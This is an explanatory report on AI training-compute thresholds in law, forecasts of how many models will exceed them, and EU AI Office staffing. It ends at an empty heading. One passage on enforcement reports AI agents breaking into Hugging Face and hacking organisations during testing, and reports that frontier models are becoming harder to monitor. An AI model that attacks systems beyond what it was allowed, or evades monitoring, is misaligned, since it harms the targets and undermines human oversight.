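# Forecasting how many AI models will exceed training-compute thresholds, and why regulation depends on the number

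## What compute thresholds are and which laws use them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to an AI model or to the company that trained it. The European Union, South Korea and three American states have written such thresholds into law. A developer whose training run exceeds the threshold takes on additional duties, such as assessing the model for severe risks and reporting serious incidents.

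Developers use several times more computation to train their largest models each year, so dozens of models can exceed a fixed threshold a few years after legislators set it, even if only a handful did at the time. A regulator who has to staff an office or decide whether to change the threshold needs some forecast of how many models will exceed it in 2028 or 2030.

### Training compute and its units

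An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on data and adjusts the parameters, and each adjustment takes a vast number of additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole process. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. Chip makers also advertise FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. The longer a chip runs, the more it adds to the training compute.

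*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on how regulators should use training compute, gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip. It performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, or about a thousand A100s running at full speed for a year. Chips do not reach full speed in real training runs. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) assumes 30% to 50% of full speed in its cost estimates, which would raise the number of chips needed to between two and three thousand.

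Researchers compare numbers of this size in orders of magnitude (OOM). One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 is one above 10^25. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Rahman and colleagues estimate that Falcon-180B, at the time the largest model with downloadable weights, used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth as much. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 25 times as much as GPT-4, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more. Larger runs may exist, because many developers publish too little for anyone to estimate their training compute with confidence.

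Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. They assume an NVIDIA H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. The estimates exclude staff costs and any experiments before the final run.

Laws and scholars differ on which computation counts toward a model's training total. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training) and then refine it, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, and added 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Many companies may also fine-tune the same model, and each would have to measure again. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No.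 53* (2025) counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act also counts the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler's percentages date from just before OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, and developers train such models with much more reinforcement learning. A forecaster who uses only pre-training figures will therefore probably undercount the models these laws cover.

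### Why legislators chose compute

The legislators wanted to regulate the developers of the few models that might do severe harm and leave everyone else alone. In the findings that open Senate Bill No. 53, California's legislators wrote of tracking the frontier, meaning the most advanced models of the day, while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Compute serves this purpose fairly well, since a company that can afford a very large training run can usually afford compliance staff.

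According to Heim and Koessler, the main reason to base thresholds on training compute is that it correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts data. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks, and more capable models are more useful to people with bad intentions and more widely relied on.

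A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data before the run begins, and has good reason to, because a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. A law can therefore impose duties before release, or even during training, when theft of the model may already be a danger. The number of users is known only after release, and capability tests need a trained model. A developer may also be able to adjust a benchmark score without changing the model much, whereas cutting compute to stay under a threshold produces a weaker model if the algorithms stay the same. Outsiders can check the compute figure to some extent, since a cloud company can see how much computation a customer used without seeing what the customer built.

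Compute is only loosely related to risk, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. In their account, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and capabilities sometimes seem to jump while loss declines smoothly. The correlation between capability and risk is the weakest, because the harm a capable model does depends on who tries to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

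They therefore conclude that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties that depend on it should be. Compute should serve as a first filter to identify the models that developers must report, test and assess. The test results should then determine which safeguards each model needs. A regulator may require some precautions from the start, provided the developer can drop them if the model proves harmless. Other fields use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

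Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that place it in the systemic-risk category. Its provider can try to show that it poses no such risk, and the European Commission can add models to the category on other grounds, such as their number of users. The number of models above the threshold therefore approximates the number in the category, and is the only part of it that forecasters can readily project.

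In a 2024 critique, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker doubts that compute tracks risk well and warns that thresholds may soon become obsolete. In response, Heim and Koessler concede that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, and that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. But they argue that a first filter can tolerate such errors as long as it sets aside the great majority of models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and that no better measure is available early enough.

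That defence of thresholds as a first filter seems sound, but a filter saves effort only while most models fall below it. Heim and Koessler themselves note that as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover smaller developers, and compliance and oversight will cost more. Whether the defence still holds for a given threshold in 2030 depends partly on how many models will be above it.

### The thresholds in law

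The American state laws share most of their wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and California's statute both define a "frontier model" as one with broad training data and a wide range of uses that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition. The enacted law keeps the 10^26 figure, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

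| Law | Amount | Who is bound | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models, on a presumption they can contest | In force; duties have applied since August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines under the AI Act | More than 10^23 FLOP | Providers of models that can generate language, images or video; an indicator that a model is general-purpose | Published July 2025; not binding in themselves |
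| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | The same two groups, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | The same two groups | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
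| South Korea, AI Basic Act and its decree | At least 10^26 FLOP | AI businesses whose systems also meet the decree's other criteria | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Companies developing such models | History: President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Exporters of the weights of closed models | History: the Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |

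Governor Hochul signed New York's original act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, a negotiated amendment that replaced its text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's figure in the table may also change because the law's definitions are due for annual updating, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

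Two details of wording affect what a forecaster should count. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" is someone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one, intending to use that much compute. A company can come under the law months before it releases anything, so a count of released models will omit it. The American texts also cover both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act covers only floating-point operations. Most training today uses floating-point arithmetic, so the difference is small, but Heim and Koessler advise the EU to adopt the broader term in case that changes.

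The European threshold of 10^25 covered the leading models of mid-2024, while the American threshold of 10^26, then in the executive order, was meant for future models. According to Heim and Koessler, one model available in the EU in July 2024 had an officially reported figure above 10^25, Inflection-2 from the American start-up Inflection AI. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and perhaps a handful of others above that threshold. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The largest known training run is now Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, which is about fifty times the European threshold and five times the American one.

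### How fast the frontier moves

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

Other published growth figures describe different sets of models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended "4-5x/year" in 2024 as a summary for notable and frontier models together. "Notable" is a wider category that also includes models selected for their citations or historical importance. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010. Because the 4.4 and fivefold figures cover different models, the gap between them is not evidence that growth has sped up. The fivefold figure is the relevant one for questions about the largest language models.

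At that rate, if a threshold matches the training compute of the largest model on the day a law passes, the largest model will use ten times the threshold about 17 months later and 125 times the threshold after three years. Uncertainty about the growth rate matters more over longer periods. Over four years, the largest model's compute grows by a factor of 256 if it increases fourfold a year, and by nearly 1,300 if it increases sixfold.

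The 10^23 FLOP threshold shows how a fixed threshold can come to cover many models as training compute grows. In the dataset of Rahman and colleagues, the first models to exceed it were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing programs that DeepMind published in 2017. The next was Google's Meena, a language model, in 2020. Another 21 appeared in 2022 and 42 in 2023. By early April 2024, the dataset held 81 models above the threshold and another 86 that might qualify but had no confirmed training details. The Commission now treats this amount of compute, which was extraordinary in 2017, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

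Part of the reason is that a training run of a given size keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, which cuts the hardware cost of such a run by about a third annually. If rental prices fell at the same rate, the 10^25 FLOP run that Heim and Koessler priced at $7 million would cost about $2 million three years later. Companies far smaller than OpenAI or Google can pay that. The growth rate of the largest model's training compute determines how far the frontier is from the threshold, but the number of models in between depends on how many developers follow the frontier and how far behind they are.

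## How a regulator's workload depends on the number of models

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the providers of general-purpose models, has to handle each model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a separate case. The office also deals with companies as a whole and with incidents, and this work may not grow as fast as the number of models. A forecast of model counts therefore predicts the office's work on individual models much better than it predicts the rest.

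### One model under the EU AI Act

Suppose a company plans to train a language model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The presumption in Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* applies, so the model can enter the systemic-risk category before anyone has tested it.

Under *Article 52*, the company then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will. A company that has planned a training run of this size knows in advance roughly how much compute it will use, so it may notify the Commission well before the model is on sale or in any public database.

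When a company notifies the Commission that its model exceeds the threshold, it may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission has to assess the argument and reject it if the company has not substantiated it. Such disputes will probably become more common as more models exceed the threshold. Each year, a fixed threshold covers more companies whose models are slightly above it but far behind the frontier. These companies have a better case than a leading developer, which would struggle to argue that its best model poses no systemic risk.

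The Commission can also place a model in the category on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. These cases may stay rare for now, because the Commission gave low priority in 2026 to further rules on the criteria for designation, according to an internal document that Bertuzzi described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026).

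Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, neither an official list nor the number of notifications appears to be public. Forecasters therefore have no official count to start from, and outsiders cannot tell how often providers have contested the presumption.

According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), Article 55 requires a company whose model is in the category to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The company must also report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the model against theft and misuse. The company does most of this work, and the AI Office checks it. A second model needs its own evaluation, but the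 same security staff and systems can usually protect both.

Much of the risk management also belongs to the company as a whole. The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that helps providers demonstrate compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has not, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Under the code, each provider has a Safety and Security Framework that describes who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work and who provides assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the provider must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company with six models still has one set of these arrangements, which the AI Office can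 review once.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order the provider to reduce risks. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a provider merely for refusing an information request, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

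Using these powers takes staff time. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, covers how providers technically give access to a model and how independent experts are selected, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before fining a provider, the Commission must let it respond to the preliminary findings and submit evidence, under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission has to process every notification, but it decides how often to use these powers, including how many models to evaluate each year.

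The table sets out what drives the Commission's own work at each step.

| Step | The Commission's work grows with |
|---|---|
| Notifications and the public list | Models |
| Contested presumptions | Models whose providers object |
| Designations and reassessments | Models the Commission designates, with repeat requests possible every six months |
| Checking evaluations and risk mitigation | Models, although a provider's models share much of their risk management |
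| Checking cybersecurity | Mostly providers |
| Following up serious incidents | Incidents |
| Information requests | Mostly providers |
| The Commission's own evaluations | Models the Commission selects |
| Restrictions and fines | Suspected breaches |

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the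 most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a training summary, including those far below 10^25 FLOP, so "more than 30" is not the number of companies above that threshold. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose model providers, notes that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

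The requests are better evidence of how the office organises its supervision. The office sends questions to many companies at once, and can then evaluate a particular model if the information is insufficient. Its workload probably depends more on the number of companies in the first stage and on the number of models in the second.

But even a routine check can require counting models. Around the start of enforcement, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* compared providers' published training summaries. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab could not tell whether Sol needed its own. If Luna is the base model for Sol, one summary may be enough for both.

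Incidents involving two companies' models then created a good deal of work for the regulator. In July 2026, an agent powered by two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI development platform. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). The incidents became the first test of the EU's new powers, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

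By late November, the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. These inquiries concerned a handful of models, and might have taken no more work if there had been twice as many models slightly above 10^25 FLOP.

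This gives some support to Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement. She told Soares that regulators should focus on the small number of providers developing the most capable models. If the AI Office does so, its most demanding work will depend on how many companies are at the frontier, and a forecast of how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP will be a poor guide to that workload.

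The office still cannot ignore the other models. The law requires it to deal with every notification, and a provider that contests the presumption needs an answer even if its model is obscure. The work per model could also increase. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' declarations about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about compute use and evaluation results. Reading a provider's evaluation report might take an official days, whereas repeating the tests would take a team and a lot of computing power.

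### Staff per model

Before the August powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In press reports from the end of July, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the evaluation unit (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and McNeil wrote that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear whether those 38 are additional to the 40 in the safety unit or largely the same people. If they are all additional, close to 80 people could be supervising models.

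The other hundred or so staff do different work. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had well over 100 responsibilities. Since August the office has also enforced rules on some finished AI systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

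*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the number of models from the total compute spent on AI. Its median forecast is that 45 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025, 77 by the end of 2026, 117 by the end of 2027 and 165 by the end of 2028. Subtracting each total from the next gives a rough number of new models per year. The table compares these figures with a safety unit that stays at 40 people.

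| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models in the year | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| All models by the end of the year | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Staff per new model | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Staff per model in total | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

If most of the work comes when a model first enters the category, the unit would need about 60 people in 2028 to have as many per new model as in 2026. If the unit has to keep watching every model after release, it would need about 86 to have as many per model in the category. The actual requirement probably lies in between, because providers withdraw old models and a model with few users needs little attention.

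The forecast is also very uncertain. Kumar and Manning give a 90% interval of 103 to 306 models for the end of 2028. Across that range, keeping the 2026 ratio of staff to all models would take 54 to 159 people.

All these ratios are only illustrative, mainly because Kumar and Manning count models worldwide. A company may sell a Chinese model only in China, which leaves the AI Office nothing to supervise. Other companies may keep a model out of the EU to avoid the rules. But the forecast leaves out businesses that may acquire duties of their own by modifying someone else's model. Kumar and Manning think errors are possible in both directions and do not estimate the net effect.

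Subtracting one year's median total from the next year's can also give the wrong median for the number of new models. In a forecast with three simulated futures, the total might rise over a year from 100 models to 160, from 110 to 130, and from 150 to 170. The median total rises from 110 to 160, which suggests 50 new models, but the futures add 60, 20 and 20, so the median number of new models is 20. The error in the table is probably much smaller, because a simulation with a high total in one year tends to have a high total in the next. Anyone planning a budget should still calculate the yearly additions within each simulation and take their median.

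The staffing figure in the ratio is also inexact, because the office can use outside help. According to the European Commission, it can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It also planned to spend €9.08 million on contractors to help monitor compliance and assess risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Neither the panel nor the contractors add officials who can make decisions, but contractors can do some of the testing.

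The office would have to recruit faster for its staff to grow as quickly as the number of models. Euronews (2025) reported that it had about 100 staff in May 2025 and planned to reach 140 by the end of that year. It had passed 140 by the time of Virkkunen's reply in 2026, an increase of roughly 40%. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the total number of models grows by 71% during 2026 and by 41% in 2028, when growth is slowest. The comparison is loose because the staff figures cover the whole office. Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

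### Laws that mainly regulate developers

In California, New York and Illinois, a regulator's workload depends more on the number of companies than on the number of models. A company becomes a frontier developer with its first training run above the threshold, and later runs do not change that status. Its revenue determines whether it has the heavier duties. Under California's SB 53, for instance, a large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year, regardless of how many frontier models it has.

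Some work still recurs with each model or incident. California requires developers to produce a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. But the statute has no equivalent of the EU procedure in which the provider notifies the regulator of each model and may contest its classification, and the model is then added to a public list.

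A state official needs to forecast how many developers will have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and how many of those will have enough revenue to face full duties. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP. That would mean about 20 developers if each had released four of these models on average, or about ten if each had released eight. The revenue condition would further reduce the number with full duties. Published forecasts of model counts do not include the number of models per developer, so an official would have to estimate it separately.

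As computation gets cheaper and smaller companies exceed the thresholds, the two systems will also diverge. In the EU, each of these companies' models becomes a systemic-risk case unless the company successfully contests the presumption. In the American states, the same company would have only the lighter duties while its revenue stayed below $500 million.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Kumar and Manning warn that governments which underestimate the number of models may fail to build enough capacity to enforce their rules. If the Commission hired for 103 models in 2028 and 306 appeared, each official would have about three times as many models to supervise as planned. The office would still have to process notifications and answer providers that contested the presumption. It would probably do fewer of its own evaluations because they are optional, even though they are the best way to find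 out whether a provider's safety claims are true. It also could not make up the shortfall quickly. According to Transformer, the Commission recruited only 27 technology specialists for the office in two rounds of hiring.

An overestimate does little harm if it only leads the Commission to hire too many people. It is more dangerous if it leads the Commission to raise the threshold, which it is already under some pressure to do. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April 2026 observers expected tens of models to exceed 10^25 FLOP within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold. The Commission had not committed to one.

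If the Commission raised the threshold too far, providers of models with training compute between the old and new thresholds would no longer have to notify it, evaluate those models for systemic risk or report serious incidents under Article 55. The Commission could still designate a dangerous model individually, but it would have to find out about the model without the provider's notification.

Kumar and Manning suggest either excluding some models from the rules or lightening the duties for less risky models while increasing regulatory capacity. Lighter duties seem the safer choice while the forecast is this uncertain. If the Commission kept the duty to notify, it would still know which models exist and could tighten the requirements for any that proved more dangerous than expected.

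## Deciding what counts as one model

A developer may release several products from one very large training run, such as a chat model, a version that reasons at length before answering, and a later update of each. A forecaster could count these as one model or as four. The choice affects the growth rate as well as the total. If developers release more versions per training run each year, releases will grow faster than runs, and a forecaster who applies the growth rate of releases to a starting count of runs will overestimate the number of future runs.

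The right unit also depends on the law. The choice of unit matters less in the American states, which mainly regulate companies, than in the EU, which treats each model separately. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the EU's unit. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

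### Which compute a provider adds up

For the 10^25 threshold, providers must generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training and anything that later changes the model's parameters, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Providers also count the compute they use to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to select the ten. Providers can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public material.

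The Commission also leaves out testing, failed experiments and the training of helper models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. When a developer trains one model to imitate another, which is called distillation, the compute used to train the parent model does not count either. But a developer that merges the weights of several models has to add up the compute that went into all of them.

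These rules can determine whether a model near the threshold counts. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model, 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data, of which it keeps a tenth. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is above the threshold. A researcher who knew only about the pre-training would put it below, as would one who knew about everything except the discarded data and arrived at 9.2 × 10^24.

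Even the provider's own figure is approximate. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model whose training used 1.04 × 10^25.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, had asked outside experts how to define total training compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in released models, with specific exclusions. The Commission uses a similar measure for its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data. The same model can therefore have a larger official compute figure for the higher threshold than for the lower one.

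### When a modified model becomes a new one

In the Commission's view, a model begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of its development. If the provider spent months on reinforcement learning and sold the result under a new name, the Commission would still count it as the same model.

When another company modifies the model, that company, which the Commission calls a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk category, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission.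 The original developer remains the provider of the original, so the count rises by one.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company modifying it would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to become a provider, which is more than the AI Act's threshold for a whole model. But if the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the European Commission instead uses one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is roughly a quarter of the usual amount for a model of this size. If a developer keeps its training compute secret, more of the companies that modify its models may therefore become providers.

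The one-third rule also seems to leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer then trains it with another 2 × 10^24, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer has to notify the Commission. If another company does the additional training instead, it has used only 22% of the original compute, so it is not a provider by the Commission's indicator. Neither company then has a model that counts towards the threshold, although the modified model's total is still 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still designate the model individually.

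When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it thought few modifications would meet the one-third criterion, but it expected the number to grow as companies used more compute to modify models. Forecasters can probably ignore these modifications for 2026 but may need to estimate them separately for 2030.

### Judging by behaviour instead

Compute is only a rough guide to how much a modification has changed a model. A developer might fine-tune a model to gain or lose expert knowledge of chemical or biological weapons with far less than one third of the original compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre, looks at behaviour instead.

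To measure the difference, they suggest that a regulator could test both versions and compare either their scores across a range of abilities or their answers to each question. Comparing answers can reveal changes that an average hides, for example if both versions get 80% of the questions right but fail on different ones. Testing both versions takes a lot of work, so the regulator could also predict the change from the type of fine-tuning and the amount of compute and data used. Researchers would first have to test how well these factors predict behaviour.

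Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a numerical threshold. They regard choosing one as a matter of law and policy, and think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct model. Under their approach, a provider's own update could also count as a new model, which the Commission's rule does not allow.

A behavioural test would probably track risk better than the one-third rule, but it would be very hard to use for forecasting. Nobody can compare two versions before both exist, and Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers will soon be able to bound in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. With compute, forecasters can at least extend a measured trend.

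### One count per training run

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts each distinct training run as one model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training an earlier model, V3, so Epoch AI counts the two as one. It does not count post-trained variants separately because they are numerous and hard to track, but it acknowledges that some are significant in their own right and that some policy frameworks may count each variant a company deploys.

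Epoch AI's way of counting a developer's own models is very close to the Commission's. Both count DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model. The main difference is that the Commission also counts large modifications by other companies, which Epoch AI generally leaves out.

The rule is difficult to apply, however, because developers often do not disclose which models share a pre-training run. Epoch AI tries not to count separate releases of the same underlying model in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, but the mid-2025 version has separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning models o1 and o3. Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 probably build on a frontier model at least as capable as GPT-4o. The three entries are correct if OpenAI pre-trained a new model for each, but they count the same run three times if o1 and o3 build on GPT-4o itself. Erben and colleagues cite OpenAI's frequent updates as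 a reason it is increasingly difficult to tell new models from modified ones.

The list also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a note that it is still in training. A forecast of notifications might include such a model, because the duty to notify can arise before training is finished, but a forecast of released models should exclude it unless Meta releases it.

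### From a worldwide count to an EU count

A forecaster needs to make several corrections to a worldwide list of models before using it to estimate the AI Office's caseload. First, the Act covers only models that a provider places on the EU market. Epoch AI's list includes ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain, and a forecaster would have to check whether each is available in the EU. A provider can place a model on the market through an app, a cloud service or an API, or by uploading it to a public repository that people in the EU can download from. A Chinese model with downloadable weights will therefore often count even if its developer has no European customers.

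A model may still count even if its developer excludes the EU. If the developer clearly rules out distribution and use there, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the provider.

The model must also be general-purpose. The Commission's indicator for this includes models that generate video from text. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3 exceed 10^25 FLOP, based on the quality of their videos and the companies' computing resources. If it is right, these models meet the indicator. The Commission recognises that video models usually have a narrower range of abilities than language models, so their providers may have a better chance of contesting the presumption of systemic risk. But a forecaster should count them unless the Commission accepts such a challenge.

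A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather is outside the rules regardless of its training compute. This exclusion did not change the mid-2025 list, because Epoch AI searched for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 FLOP and found none.

Models used only inside a company are the hardest to count. The Act's definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. But the European Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to run a paid service might therefore have to comply. Epoch AI's forecast covers only publicly known models, so it would miss such a model.

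Release dates also affect the count, because providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so a provider could release an improved version in 2026 and still have until August 2027. Another company that significantly changes an old model seems to have no such grace period. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, interprets the rules to mean that they should apply to the modified model if the company makes the change on or after 2 August 2025. The number of models with duties in force could therefore jump in August 2027 without any new training run.

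### One family under three rules

The GPT-4o family shows how much these choices matter. OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 before August 2025. The counts in the table assume that all three were on the EU market by then and were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The table gives one set of counts if the three models share a pre-training run, and another if OpenAI pre-trained a new model for o3.

| Rule | One shared run | Separate run for o3 |
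|---|---|---|
| Separate entries, as on Epoch AI's list | 3 | 3 |
| Distinct training runs | 1 | 2 |
| Models with EU duties in force before August 2027 | 0 | 0 |

From 2 August 2027, the EU figure becomes one or two, the same as the number of distinct runs. A behavioural test could give any number from one to three, depending on how much change the regulator required.

New models would also affect the counts differently. If OpenAI had released a fourth model from the shared run in 2026, the number of separate entries would have risen to four and the other two counts would have stayed the same. OpenAI could instead have given another company the weights of GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If that company had trained the model further with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a third of the original compute, then on Clifford Chance's reading the EU count would have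 gone from zero to one immediately, with the other company as the provider.

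## Estimating how many models exceed a threshold today

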